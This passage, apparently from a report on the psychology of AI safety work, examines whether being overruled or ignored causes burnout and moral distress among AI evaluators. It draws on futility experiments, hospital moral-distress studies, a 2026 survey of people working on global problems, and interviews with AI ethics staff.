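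In the second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built toy figures, each from 40 Lego pieces. They earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that. In one group, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. In the other, which the researchers called the Sisyphus condition, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed the same pieces back. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2. The typical student in the Sisyphus group stopped when the next figure would have paid $1.40, compared with $1.01 in the other group.

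Building speed also predicted output less well in the Sisyphus group. The correlation between speed and the number of figures built was 0.84 among students whose figures stayed on the desk and 0.25 among those who saw their figures taken apart. With 20 people in each group these correlations are rough, but they suggest that pointless work can discourage capable people in particular. When Ariely and colleagues paid other people to guess the results, most expected the dismantling to reduce output but underestimated the effect by about half. A manager might similarly underestimate how much an unanswered report discourages the person who wrote it.

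The researchers present the Lego study as a replication of the first result with a different task. This makes the result somewhat more credible, but the same team ran both studies, on small groups of students at two elite universities.

The students were assigned to groups at random, so the difference in output must have come from how their work was treated and not from the kind of person who chose it. Surveys of nurses can't separate these two causes. The experiments also rule out overwork as the cause, since the students who lost interest did less work than the others.

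The experiments do not show that futility causes burnout. The researchers measured when people stopped working, not whether they were exhausted or cynical. A student who found the task pointless could leave within the hour with a few dollars, while a safety employee may have a mortgage, shares in the company and colleagues who depend on them. Years of ignored work might have a much larger effect as disappointments accumulate, or a smaller one if people adjust their expectations or find satisfaction elsewhere in the job. A letter-finding task also has almost no purpose to begin with, so people who took a safety job to prevent a catastrophe have more to lose. They may also feel moral distress if they think a release is wrong.

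Ariely and colleagues say the tasks were equally futile in every group. Nobody needed the letter counts, and the Lego figures were all identical. Some groups kept going because someone looked at each sheet and filed it, or because the finished figures stood in a row on the desk. The experiments are therefore better evidence about ignored reports than about overruled ones. An evaluator whose finding gets a careful reading and a reasoned refusal has more in common with the students whose sheets were acknowledged than with those whose sheets went unread.

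### Two invented testers

Suppose one tester works 70 hours a week at a company that acts on her reports. Another works 40 hours at a company that releases the same products on the same dates whatever he writes. The scores below are invented and use the inventory's scale from 0 to 6, with effectiveness reversed so that a high score is bad in every column. For comparison, the Spanish students in Aguayo-Estremera and colleagues' sample averaged 2.7 for exhaustion, 1.7 for cynicism and 1.5 for lack of effectiveness.

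| | Exhaustion | Cynicism | Lack of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 70 hours, reports acted on | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Just after two weeks' leave | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| After six months with more authority | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Works 40 hours, reports ignored | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Just after two weeks' leave | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| After six months with more authority | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Two weeks off should help the first tester a lot, although her exhaustion will return if she goes back to 70-hour weeks. The second tester comes back a little more rested to a company that still ignores his reports. He may even feel worse if the company launched something against his advice while he was away.

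"More authority" here means the power to hold a launch for two weeks until an executive answers the report in writing. For the first tester, this mostly means extra meetings. The second tester should become less cynical and feel more effective, as long as the power sometimes changes a launch. If the executive always waits out the two weeks and launches anyway, the second tester has a new reason to think that nothing works.

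These predictions follow Maslach and Leiter, who match remedies to symptoms. They pair exhaustion with a lighter workload and better recovery, cynicism with better relationships and shared values, and a weak sense of effectiveness with recognition. They also warn that there are few good trials of remedies and that nobody yet knows whether a remedy has to fit the particular problem.

If the second tester recovered fully after two weeks at the beach, the predictions would be wrong. His problem would probably have been tiredness, whatever he believed about his reports.

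### Three objections

One could object that the three dimensions overlap too much to make this comparison meaningful. Among the Spanish students, the correlation was 0.50 between exhaustion and cynicism, 0.40 between cynicism and low effectiveness, and only 0.20 between exhaustion and low effectiveness. *Areas of work-life in Spanish hostelry professionals* describes the correlation between exhaustion and cynicism as very high.

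Because cynicism and exhaustion overlap, the second tester is unusual. His cynicism score of 4.4 is two standard deviations above the students' average. With a correlation of 0.5, people that cynical would on average be one standard deviation above the mean for exhaustion, at about 4.0. His invented score of 3.0 assumes that his short week protects him. In a real company, many people whose reports change nothing would look tired, and a manager could easily mistake their problem for overwork. Low effectiveness overlaps less with exhaustion, but the inventory's questions about it partly concern competence, so they may miss people who are confident in their work but ignored.

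A more serious objection is that burnout may be the same thing as depression. Maslach and Leiter discuss a study in which burnout and depression scores correlated at 0.77. They reply that both questionnaires in the study mainly measured fatigue, and they count five of the nine depression questions as questions about tiredness. That count favors their argument, because it includes loss of interest, which psychiatrists treat as a central symptom of depression. Maslach and Leiter also helped create the General Survey, so they have a stake in the argument.

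But the figures they collect from studies using the Maslach inventory are lower. Measures of depression correlated with exhaustion at 0.33 to 0.61, with cynicism or coldness towards patients at 0.28 to 0.47, and with low effectiveness at 0.14 and 0.21. A correlation of 0.47 means that the two scores share about 22 per cent of their variation. Low effectiveness, a symptom one would expect from futility, correlated least with depression. A Finnish study followed people over time and found that burnout and depression each predicted later changes in the other, which suggests that the two are related but doesn't show that they are the same illness.

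The leave test can't show whether futility is the cause in any one person, because someone with depression may also come back from two weeks' holiday feeling no better, as the second tester does. Changing jobs would be a more informative test. If futility is the cause, the second tester should improve at a company that acts on his reports, whereas depression may well persist. He should see a doctor before changing jobs.

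Before a release, safety staff work longer hours and have more of their warnings rejected. Researchers who surveyed them in launch week would therefore struggle to tell whether overwork or being ignored had worn them down.

Separating the effects of overwork and futility is hard partly because it takes a large sample. If hours and perceived futility correlate at 0.7 across employees, a study needs about twice as many people as it would if they were uncorrelated to estimate each effect with the same precision (1 ÷ (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 2). At 0.9 it needs about five times as many, and safety teams are often too small for that. Surveying the same people again a month after launch would help, since hours have fallen by then but the company's answer to their reports has not changed. Researchers could also compare testers who worked equally long on one launch but differed in how much the company acted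 on their reports.

Even a well-designed study might find that the two strains interact. *“Areas of Worklife scale” (AWS) short version (Spanish)* describes an older theory of job stress, the demand-control model, in which heavy demands are the main source of strain and do more harm to people with little control over their work. The revised theory of helplessness also suggests that the two strains interact. If so, the fourth premise may hold only in a weaker form, in which ignoring a tester's reports does limited damage in a quiet month but makes a 70-hour week much harder to bear.

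## Moral distress and moral injury

The two invented testers differed in how long they worked and in whether the company acted on their reports. Neither example depended on the tester believing a release was wrong. A tester who does believe this may suffer in a way that long hours and a lack of influence don't explain. Suppose her report delays a launch by a month and leads to stronger safeguards, but she still expects the model to get people killed. She may feel sick on launch day even though she knows her report made a difference.

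Researchers call this kind of strain moral distress. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from hospitals, much of it from the COVID-19 pandemic. This evidence can show how moral distress relates to burnout among people who look after patients, but how far it applies to AI safety staff depends on how similar the jobs are.

### Knowing the right course and being unable to take it

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. In his account, a nurse suffers moral distress when she knows what she should do but her institution makes it "nearly impossible to pursue the right course of action". For example, she may be sure that further treatment only prolongs a dying patient's suffering but have to give it on a doctor's orders.

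*The relationship between moral distress and clinical care quality among nurses* notes that Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty and ethical dilemmas. A nurse who can't tell whether to continue a treatment is uncertain, and one who must choose between two duties faces a dilemma. Neither has moral distress in Jameton's sense, however upset they are.

Later researchers loosened the definition. *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* (Maunder, Heeney and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that requires only a morally challenging event, psychological distress, and a causal link between them. The person need not be sure what is right or be prevented from doing it. Critics say this version exaggerates how common moral distress is and hides its causes, according to *Measuring moral distress in Swedish maternal and neonatal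 healthcare* (Akerstrom, Linden and Hadžibajramović, 2026). Almost anyone at an AI company who worries about a launch would meet the loose definition, so this report uses the narrow one.

Distress can outlast the event that caused it. Webster and Baylis used the term moral residue for what people carry with them after they have compromised themselves or been compromised by others. Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric built on this idea in 2009 with their "crescendo" model, in which each episode leaves some residue, so the next one starts from a higher level of distress and may provoke a stronger reaction. *Adverse Moral Selection* lists three possible outcomes under this model: the person goes numb, objects more and more forcefully, or burns out and leaves. *From moral distress to resilient ethical climate among general practitioners* describes the numbness as a defence against further hurt.

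Incomplete recovery alone would not produce a crescendo. Suppose, with invented figures, that each troubling release adds 4 points to a tester's distress and that three quarters of her distress fades before the next one. She would carry 1 point into the second release and 1.25 into the third, and never more than about 1.33. If releases came faster and only half of her distress faded in between, the amount carried over would level off at 4 points. For it to keep rising, as the model requires, some of the distress must never fade or she must react more strongly each time.

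Testing this would mean measuring the same people's distress repeatedly, and *Triggers and factors associated with moral distress and moral injury* notes that researchers have little data of that kind. Maunder and colleagues came close, surveying staff at a Toronto hospital six times between September 2020 and February 2022. Over the first four surveys, exhaustion rose and fell roughly in line with the waves of infection. Depersonalisation, or coldness towards patients, rose with every survey, from 4.8 to 7.5 out of 30, which fits the numbness at the end of the crescendo. But the researchers measured moral distress only once, so they could not show whether it built up.

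### Betrayal and wrongdoing

The idea of moral injury comes from work with soldiers. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam War veterans, used the term for the trauma that follows when someone in authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. Brett Litz and colleagues broadened it in 2009 to include the trauma of people who commit the wrong themselves. *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury* includes their list of possible causes: acting against one's moral values, failing to prevent a violation of them, or witnessing someone else's.

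The symptoms tend to differ with the cause. D’Alessandro-Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are Healthcare Providers Leaving Their Jobs?*, explain that people who did wrong typically feel shame and guilt and withdraw from others, while people who witnessed or suffered a wrong typically become angry and cynical. An evaluator would be at risk of shame if she wrote a reassuring summary that she believed to be false, and of anger if she believed an executive's promise to hold back a dangerous model and then watched it launch.

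Being overruled is not necessarily a betrayal, however. OpenAI's and Anthropic's release policies both allow it, and an employee who knew this when she took the job can't easily claim that the company broke its word. She would have a better case if the company skipped a test it had promised to run. People also rely on unwritten promises, such as what a manager said in a job interview, and may feel just as betrayed when the company breaks them.

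In *Dimensionality of Moral Distress Among Emergency Nurses in a Non‐Western Context*, the kind of distress most strongly associated with bad outcomes resembled betrayal by trusted people or institutions more than guilt over one's own acts. The paper also suggests that years of being unable to speak up professionally might lead to moral injury as well as burnout, though it offers this as a suggestion for future research and not a finding. Safety staff complain about something close to this inability to speak up.

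The events Litz describes are supposed to be rare, high-stakes and sudden enough to leave little time to decide, which fits combat better than office work. *A Scoping Review of Moral Stressors, Moral Distress and Moral Injury* argues that the pandemic made this distinction less clear, because moral injury among hospital staff typically came from many smaller strains over months. Model releases fall somewhere in between, since they recur and are expected well in advance, but a few could have enormous consequences.

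### Separate conditions or one continuum

Researchers disagree about whether moral distress, moral injury and burnout are separate conditions. D'Alessandro-Lowe and colleagues describe two accounts that place them on a scale. Litz and Patricia Kerig regard moral injury as more disabling than moral distress because it damages a person's identity and beliefs. Rosen and colleagues propose a longer continuum, from moral awareness through distress and injury to burnout. In their view, someone with burnout is "beyond feeling" and no longer distressed. Neither account has much empirical support yet.

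Other sources distinguish burnout from moral injury. *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout* traces burnout to a chronic imbalance between the demands of a job and a person's resources for coping, and moral injury to a violation of moral identity or trust. It adds that moral distress may disappear once the obstacle does, whereas moral injury remains. This suggests that giving evaluators a veto over releases would help show which condition they have. Those with moral distress should soon feel better, but those with moral injury would still be affected by the earlier release.

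The dispute affects how to read the evidence for the fourth premise. If burnout is the last stage of moral distress, a correlation between them tells us little about what causes burnout. If they are separate, a team could score low on a burnout survey even if its members are in severe moral distress.

In *Moral Distress and Occupational Burnout in US Physicians*, Tutty, West and colleagues (2026) asked 5,741 practising doctors to rate their moral distress over the previous two weeks from 0 to 10. The doctors also answered the Maslach questions on exhaustion and depersonalisation, and a high score on either counted as burnout. Among doctors who rated their distress at 0, 18 per cent had burnout, compared with 92 per cent of those who rated it at 10.

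Among the doctors with burnout, 61 per cent reported high distress, meaning a score of 4 or more. Rosen's account implies that this group should have reported little distress, since they should be past feeling it. The other 39 per cent may have gone numb, or they may just have been overworked, and there is no way to tell which from a single survey. A quarter of the highly distressed doctors did not have burnout. Distress correlated with exhaustion at 0.55, so the two scores shared about 30 per cent of their variation.

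These numbers seem to fit two overlapping conditions better than one condition with two names. *We are still in it*, a paper on crisis-response workers, models them this way, with shared sources and symptoms but some features belonging to only one. Rosen and colleagues could still be right about how a particular person gets worse over the years, but testing that would take repeated surveys.

### Burnout and moral distress in hospitals

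The link between moral distress and burnout appears in most hospital studies. Sonis, Pathman and colleagues (2022), in *A national study of moral distress among U.S. internal medicine physicians*, surveyed 810 doctors in autumn 2020 with the same 0-to-10 scale. Average distress was only 2.4, though 13 per cent scored 6 or more. The researchers sorted the answers into four levels: none, low, moderate and high. With each step up, the odds of burnout were 2.0 times as high and the odds of intending to leave patient care were 1.6 times as high, after adjustment for personal characteristics and exposure to COVID-19. (Odds are not probabilities. If 20 per cent of a group has burnout, doubling the odds raises the share to 33 per cent.)

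Doctors with low distress were barely more likely to have burnout or to plan to leave than doctors with none, but those with high distress had 7.3 times the odds of burnout and 3.0 times the odds of planning to leave. If safety staff are similar, ordinary unease before a launch probably matters little, and a small group with severe distress accounts for most of the problem. The study measured burnout with a single question about exhaustion, so its results don't cover cynicism.

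In Sweden, Akerstrom and colleagues surveyed 951 midwives, doctors and nurses in maternity and neonatal care. They classed distress as high if a person was badly troubled by at least five of ten situations that were not rare for them. Of those surveyed, 28 per cent had high distress. In this group, 21 per cent had severe burnout complaints, compared with 7 per cent of the other staff.

Unsafe staffing and pressure to cut costs troubled respondents most, meeting the researchers' threshold for 43 and 42 per cent of them respectively. The situation most like a safety employee's, dropping a moral concern because colleagues or managers had asked for nothing to be done, met it for only 17 per cent. So the questionnaire partly measures overwork through its effects on patients. Someone who has too many patients to look after properly will score high on moral distress and will also be tired. Akerstrom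 and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two would require measuring working conditions as well.

Long hours don't seem to explain much of it, though. Among the doctors in Tutty and colleagues' survey, each extra hour of work a week was associated with about 1 per cent higher odds of high distress. At that rate, a doctor who worked 60 hours instead of 40 would have odds about 1.2 times as high. Doctors in emergency medicine had odds three times as high as those in the internal medicine subspecialties. Hours are an imperfect measure of understaffing, since a short shift with too few staff can be worse than a long one with a full team.

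Two studies also offer some evidence about being ignored. In the Toronto study, staff rated 27 situations by how often they occurred and how much distress they caused, which gave each situation a score of up to 16. Compromised care due to a lack of resources averaged 4.2. Administrators' failure to act on a problem that was harming care averaged 3.3, and fear of retribution for speaking up averaged 3.2. In the study by Sonis and colleagues, doctors whose leaders listened to staff about COVID-19 had less distress, but this association almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether doctors felt valued by their organisation. Perhaps listening helps mainly because it makes people feel valued. If so, an executive who heard an evaluator out might still ease her distress somewhat, even after overruling her.

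*Moral distress and burnout in internal medicine residents* (Sajjadi, Norena and colleagues, 2017) found that among 43 doctors in training in British Columbia, moral distress correlated with depersonalisation (0.39) but not significantly with exhaustion (0.29). The sample is too small to establish this contrast, which would have supported the argument about futility by distinguishing moral distress from overwork. With about 42 people, the true correlation with depersonalisation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, and the one with exhaustion from 0 to 0.55. In Tutty and colleagues' much larger sample, distress correlated slightly more with exhaustion than with depersonalisation.

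### Wanting to leave

Distressed staff are also more likely to say they want to leave. Pohjola, Grauman and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians*, surveyed Swedish dietitians, who scored their distress on a scale from 0 to 432. The median was 120 among the 34 who were considering leaving their job and 62 among the 149 who were not. The four studies below used different questions and different cutoffs between low and high distress, so the rows are not comparable.

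| Study | What staff said | Low distress | High distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutty and colleagues | Intend to leave their practice within two years | 18% | 34% |
| Akerstrom and colleagues | Often or always consider looking for other work | 14% | 32% |
| Maunder and colleagues | Considering leaving their job or healthcare | 5% | 38% |
| Pohjola and colleagues | Considering leaving their job | 4% (lowest quarter) | 39% (highest quarter) |

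The contrast is largest in the two smallest studies. The Toronto hospital's low-distress group contained only 22 people with patient contact to begin with, so 5 per cent of it is about one person. The dietitians were volunteers recruited mainly through a professional association, so they may not be typical of the profession.

Wanting to leave is also much more common than leaving. About 15 per cent of the dietitians said they had left a job because of moral distress. This figure is a more direct measure of retention than the wish to leave, but it relies on people's own explanations of decisions they may have made years earlier.

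It is unclear whether moral distress makes people want to leave their jobs independently of burnout. In a study of 398 Canadian healthcare workers by D'Alessandro-Lowe and colleagues, moral distress and betrayal-type moral injury both predicted wanting to leave, but neither did once burnout was added to the analysis. Moral distress may lead to burnout, which then makes people want to leave. But the questionnaires overlap, and burnout may simply have been the better measure of the same unhappiness. An earlier Canadian survey of 1,204 workers, which the paper cites, found that all three predicted leaving. In Toronto, moral distress still predicted it after adjustment for exhaustion and depersonalisation, although that result depends heavily on the 22 people with minimal distress.

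### Which comes first

Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether moral distress leads to burnout or whether people with burnout find more situations morally unbearable. Maunder and colleagues designed their analysis to distinguish between these two explanations.

The researchers had moral distress scores for 213 people. They excluded 62 who had no regular contact with patients, 79 per cent of whom reported minimal distress, and analysed the other 151. They compared burnout in autumn 2020 with moral distress the following spring, and then that moral distress with burnout in early 2022.

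People with more depersonalisation in the autumn had more moral distress in the spring, but earlier exhaustion made no significant difference. People with more moral distress in the spring had more exhaustion and depersonalisation nine months later. The link between moral distress and a later reduced sense of accomplishment was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Maunder and colleagues suggest that burnout and moral distress each make the other worse.

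It is odd that coldness towards patients should lead to moral distress, since people who have stopped caring should have less to be distressed about. Maunder and colleagues suggest that people become cold as a defence, only once the strain is already severe. If so, coldness would be a sign of that strain and might not itself cause distress.

The second comparison is seriously flawed because the researchers did not adjust for each person's initial burnout when they used moral distress to predict burnout in 2022. A nurse whose chaotic ward caused both burnout and moral distress throughout the pandemic would contribute to both results, even if neither condition affected the other. A better study would measure both at every survey and test whether a rise in one came before a rise in the other in the same person. Maunder and colleagues cite two other studies in which moral distress predicted later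 burnout, but neither tested whether burnout predicted later moral distress.

Moral distress may make AI safety staff cynical, and cynicism may also make them more prone to moral distress. A cynical tester's moral complaints therefore don't prove to his manager that the company's releases made him cynical. He may have become cynical for some other reason and then started to see every launch as morally wrong.

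### Whether safety staff meet the conditions

Under Jameton's definition, a person experiences moral distress when they are confident about what is right but a constraint prevents them from doing it. Moral residue also requires that the person took part in the harm, because it comes from having compromised oneself. Without this condition, anyone who read about a bad release could claim to be morally distressed by it.

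Suppose a company asks its evaluators to sign a system card before a launch, and one of them signs even though she thinks the launch is wrong. She meets the first condition. Whether she meets the second depends on what she thinks her duty was. If it was to stop the launch, she could not do it, because the chief executive decides. If it was to describe the danger accurately to the people in charge and to the public, she has done it and nobody stopped her.

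Whether an evaluator takes part in a wrong by signing a model card depends on what the card says. If it describes the danger plainly, her signature helps to warn people, but if she thinks it plays the danger down, she is vouching for a claim she believes is false and making the launch look safer than it is. Signing in the second case is closer to moral injury in Litz's sense than anything else in an evaluator's ordinary work.

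An evaluator might tell herself that the decision to release was never hers. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who use AI to choose targets, argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to choose. The evaluator understands the danger better than most people at the company but has little power to intervene, so on this view she bears little blame for the release. She does bear some for her signature, which she could have withheld. Devitt also warns that soldiers may suffer moral injury from being part of a larger system that harms civilians, which suggests that people can feel guilty even when they are blameless.

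A second evaluator refuses to sign. Her willingness to refuse when it may harm her is good evidence that she is confident in her judgement. She has also done the one right thing in her power, so she has less reason to feel guilty. But the company may have used her tests to prepare the card, and a colleague can sign in her place. If the launch then goes ahead unchanged, she may be troubled more by having watched it happen, the third kind of event on Litz's list, than by her own part in it. She may also conclude that refusing was useless, in which case her problem has become futility.

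The outside tester works for an independent organisation that a company has invited to examine its model. He may be just as sure that the launch is wrong, but the company's executives have no authority over his career, so Shay's kind of betrayal, by someone in charge, hardly applies. If his contract lets him publish his findings, the constraint on him is weak. If it doesn't, he may be worse off than an employee, since he knows about the danger and has even fewer people to tell. He also takes part in the harm, because the company can mention that independent experts tested the model without saying what they concluded.

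Many safety staff would not meet the first condition, such as the scientist who told Ahlawat and colleagues that product managers should have the last word. Someone who thinks a launch is unwise but that the right person made the decision disagrees with management but is not experiencing moral distress. The same is true of a tester who would have chosen differently but can see why a reasonable colleague would agree with the decision.

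### How the work differs from nursing

Nurses see their patients suffer, whereas an evaluator usually estimates the chance that a stranger will misuse a model, and may never learn whether anyone did. Hospital data suggest that people further from the suffering feel less moral distress. In Toronto, high moral distress affected 61 per cent of nurses but only 7 per cent of non-professional staff without patient contact. Among American doctors, pathologists had less than half the odds of high distress that doctors in the internal medicine subspecialties had.

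Pathologists may be the closest medical equivalent to evaluators. They examine samples and write reports, and other people treat the patient. But a pathologist's report usually guides the treatment, so pathologists may be calm because colleagues act on their findings, rather than because they seldom see patients. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because there is no comparison group of hospital pathologists whose reports go unused.

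A tester can be unsure whether a model will ever help anyone build a weapon and still be confident that a one in ten chance of it is too high. That confidence is harder to keep when equally qualified colleagues have read the same results and disagree. Doctors and nurses in intensive care also disagree about whether to continue treatment, but they eventually find out what happens to the patient. AI researchers can argue about a catastrophic risk for years without any event settling the question. Some will lose confidence in their judgement. Others will conclude that their colleagues are reckless, which is likely to make their distress worse.

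Moral distress also seems much less common outside medicine. Tutty and colleagues put the same question to Americans in other occupations, and 14 per cent reported high distress, compared with 42 per cent of physicians of similar age. After adjustment for hours and other characteristics, workers with a doctorate or professional degree outside medicine had about a ninth of the physicians' odds of high distress, which would correspond to a rate of roughly 7 per cent against the physicians' 42. This group's education most closely matches that of AI researchers, but the group includes lawyers and professors of literature, few of whom think their employer might cause a disaster. Safety staff could well have a higher rate, and some AI practitioners have reported moral fatigue.

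Pay and the freedom to leave ought to reduce moral distress. Some of the Canadian healthcare workers wanted to quit but felt unable to for practical reasons. A well-known AI researcher with savings, though, can probably find another job within weeks. If she can leave, her employer is not forcing her to take part in anything.

Her leaving would not stop the release, though, so she still can't do what she thinks matters most. Being free to leave also takes away an excuse. A nurse with a mortgage and only one hospital in town can say she had no choice, but a researcher who stays until her shares vest has to admit, at least to herself, that she had one. High pay may therefore protect people from exhaustion and money worries while making their guilt worse. The hospital studies can't settle this, because few participants were both well paid and easily able to leave. The doctors come closest, and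 39 per cent of those in Tutty and colleagues' survey still reported high distress.

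## What surveys and interviews with AI safety and ethics staff show

The hospital studies covered doctors, nurses and dietitians. A few researchers and journalists have questioned people who work on AI, in one small survey, some press interviews and a doctoral dissertation. Many of the people they questioned were under strain, but the evidence that ignored warnings caused it is much weaker.

### The 2026 survey

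Spencer Greenberg founded ClearerThinking.org, a website about psychology and self-improvement. His team surveyed people who work on large, neglected global problems. Some worked on AI or other threats to human survival, and others on factory farming or building the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to do as much good as they can. In June 2026 he discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in these fields.

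The number of people who answered each question varied from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Rodriguez (2026) puts the sample at about 80. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. The median respondent chose six items from a list of psychological difficulties connected with their work.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
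|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

These difficulties had led 45 per cent to consider cutting back or leaving, and 52 per cent said their effectiveness had suffered at least moderately. Very few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, although a questionnaire can't diagnose either. This is some evidence that burnout is distinct from depression.

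Respondents to this survey interpreted "burnout" for themselves. Greenberg said it could be a loss of motivation or a feeling of being too stressed to function, and he described the 59 per cent as having had some experience of it. Someone who burned out four years ago and has since recovered may have ticked the box. The figure is therefore not comparable with results from the Maslach inventory.

With 80 respondents, sampling error alone means the true burnout rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 70 per cent. A bigger problem is that respondents chose to take part. If people with burnout were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, a true rate of 32 per cent would produce the survey's 59 per cent. If exhaustion made them half as likely to answer, the true rate would be 74 per cent.

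Offering people a list also raises the numbers. On the list, 22 per cent ticked fear of death as a difficulty, but only about 9 per cent mentioned it when Greenberg's team asked an open question. Similarly, 32 per cent ticked loneliness and 28 per cent ticked relationship difficulties, while about 13 per cent mentioned either unprompted. Open questions undercount, since people leave out problems they would readily admit to.

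The podcast gave no separate results for people who work on AI or for those whose employer builds it, so an evaluator at OpenAI and a campaigner against factory farming count equally in every figure.

### Lost effectiveness

The 52 per cent figure is relevant to the sixth premise, that the strain makes safety work worse. But respondents were judging their own performance, and 60 per cent of them had imposter syndrome. People who doubt that they belong in their job may well underrate their performance. Respondents may also have overrated it, because an exhausted tester may miss a flaw and never find out.

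According to an estimate that has circulated online, mental health problems reduce the AI safety field's output by 6 to 7 per cent. A language model, Claude Fable 5, produced this figure as a rough calculation with a range of about 3 to 13 per cent, and the person who published it had only skimmed the working. Greenberg's survey couldn't supply such a number, because "moderately" doesn't specify how much output a respondent lost. If the 52 per cent who reported at least a moderate effect each lost 5 per cent of their output, the total loss would be 2.6 per cent. If each lost 25 per cent, it would be 13 per cent.

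### Hopelessness and futility

Greenberg and Rodriguez gave no figures for how much control people had over decisions or whether employers acted on their warnings. The closest figure is the 29 per cent for depression or hopelessness, which Greenberg's team combined into one item because the two often occur together.

Rodriguez introduced this part of the conversation by describing people who feel that none of their efforts matter because humanity is doomed anyway. Perceived futility is a narrower belief. A tester who expects humanity to be fine but thinks her manager never opens her reports would have no reason to tick hopelessness. A university researcher with no executive to warn might tick it after a week of bad news. The share of safety staff who feel their work is futile could therefore be higher or lower than 29 per cent.

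Assuming the same people answered for every item on the list, hopelessness could explain only part of the burnout. Burnout was reported by 59 per cent of respondents, and depression or hopelessness by 29 per cent, so at least 30 per cent, or about half of those who reported burnout, did so without reporting depression or hopelessness. At least 27 per cent reported both burnout and trouble switching off, since the two shares add up to 127 per cent.

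Some respondents said their anxiety had fallen once they started working on the problem. A couple of people, who had felt hopeless before, complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. This fits Maier and Seligman's revised theory of helplessness, in which a sense of control protects against stress.

If safety work relieves a feeling of helplessness, safety staff may have more to lose from being ignored than other employees do. Someone who took the job for that relief could lose it after a few unanswered reports. Greenberg's survey is poorly suited to testing this because it covered people still working on these problems and would have missed anyone who had already left in despair.

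### Reporting on ethics teams in 2022

Journalists were writing about burnout among responsible-AI staff before ChatGPT appeared. In *Responsible AI has a burnout problem*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heikkilä (2022) reported that Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, realised after two years at Google that she needed a break. She had started having regular breakdowns, which had never happened to her before. She recognised the problem as burnout only after talking to a therapist, and she took medical leave because of stress.

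Abhishek Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and worked as a responsible-AI consultant, told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in such teams. IAPP's *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022), a news summary from an association of privacy professionals, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who directed Twitter's machine-learning ethics team: "It almost feels like you can't take a break." She also said she had once "burned out really hard".

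These are first-hand accounts from people who led well-known teams, so they are good evidence that burnout happened there. They don't show how common it was, because a reporter writing about burnout looks for people who have had it. Gupta, who advised companies on responsible AI, may have been right that burnout was spreading, or may just have met more of these teams as the field grew.

The causes are harder to establish. Chowdhury's complaint about being unable to take a break is closer to overwork than to futility. Mitchell's breakdowns are evidence of severe stress but do not by themselves show what caused it. MIT Technology Review also linked burnout to a lack of support that can leave responsible-AI staff feeling undervalued. In Maslach and Leiter's terms, that is a problem of reward, which can arise even when a company follows its ethics team's advice, for example if a tester gets no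 thanks for a finding that delays a launch.

### "Ethical fatigue"

The clearest complaint about futility comes from *Beyond the Algorithm*, a dissertation on bias in AI. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed practitioners across North America for 45 to 75 minutes each. She reports nine participants, although her table lists ten and one passage mentions eleven. All had at least three years' experience building or overseeing AI systems, but they were not a sample of safety staff at AI companies. They included founders, consultants, data scientists and a project manager.

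Several participants described what Malone-Gawu calls "ethical fatigue". An AI architect said that "you get tired of bringing up fairness" when every meeting ends with targets and deadlines. The architect still cared about ethics but found that delivery always came first. Others said that colleagues repeatedly dismissed fairness as impractical or unprofitable. One described becoming "the conscience in the room", which "gets heavy". Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain, because their teams expected them to supply perspectives that nobody else had.

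The architect's remark links tiredness to repeatedly raising the same concern without result, a link that none of the percentages from Greenberg's survey can show. It is the most direct support here for the fourth premise, that expecting to be ignored causes its own kind of strain. But the architect mentioned deadlines in the same remark, and people with constant deadlines are often overworked. Some staff may also have worried about their careers, since the ethics staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described acute personal risk and pressure.

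Malone-Gawu set out to study where bias comes from, what harm it does and how to reduce it, and she reports the fatigue as a supplementary finding. It is a little more believable because she was not looking for burnt-out people, but this also means that she did not measure it. She used no burnout questionnaire and did not follow anyone over time to check her suggestion that such fatigue leads people to disengage. She attributes the term "ethical fatigue" to several participants but also lists it among the labels she applied to the transcripts, so it is hard to tell whether they chose it or she did.

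One participant was an exception, because ethics checks had become a normal stage of software development at their workplace. It would be useful to know whether people there were less tired, since they presumably had deadlines too.

### Disturbing test material

Red-teaming could harm testers even at a company that fixed every flaw they found. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) attribute this danger to the testing itself. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist, get the model to produce the propaganda, record how harmful it is, and then start again.

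Pendse and colleagues call red-teamers' work "interactional labor" and compare each part with another job. Actors play violent people, mental health professionals have to come to terms with their own role in possible harm, conflict photographers document terrible events, and content moderators look at disturbing material all day. The comparison makes the risk plausible but does not show how many red-teamers it affects.

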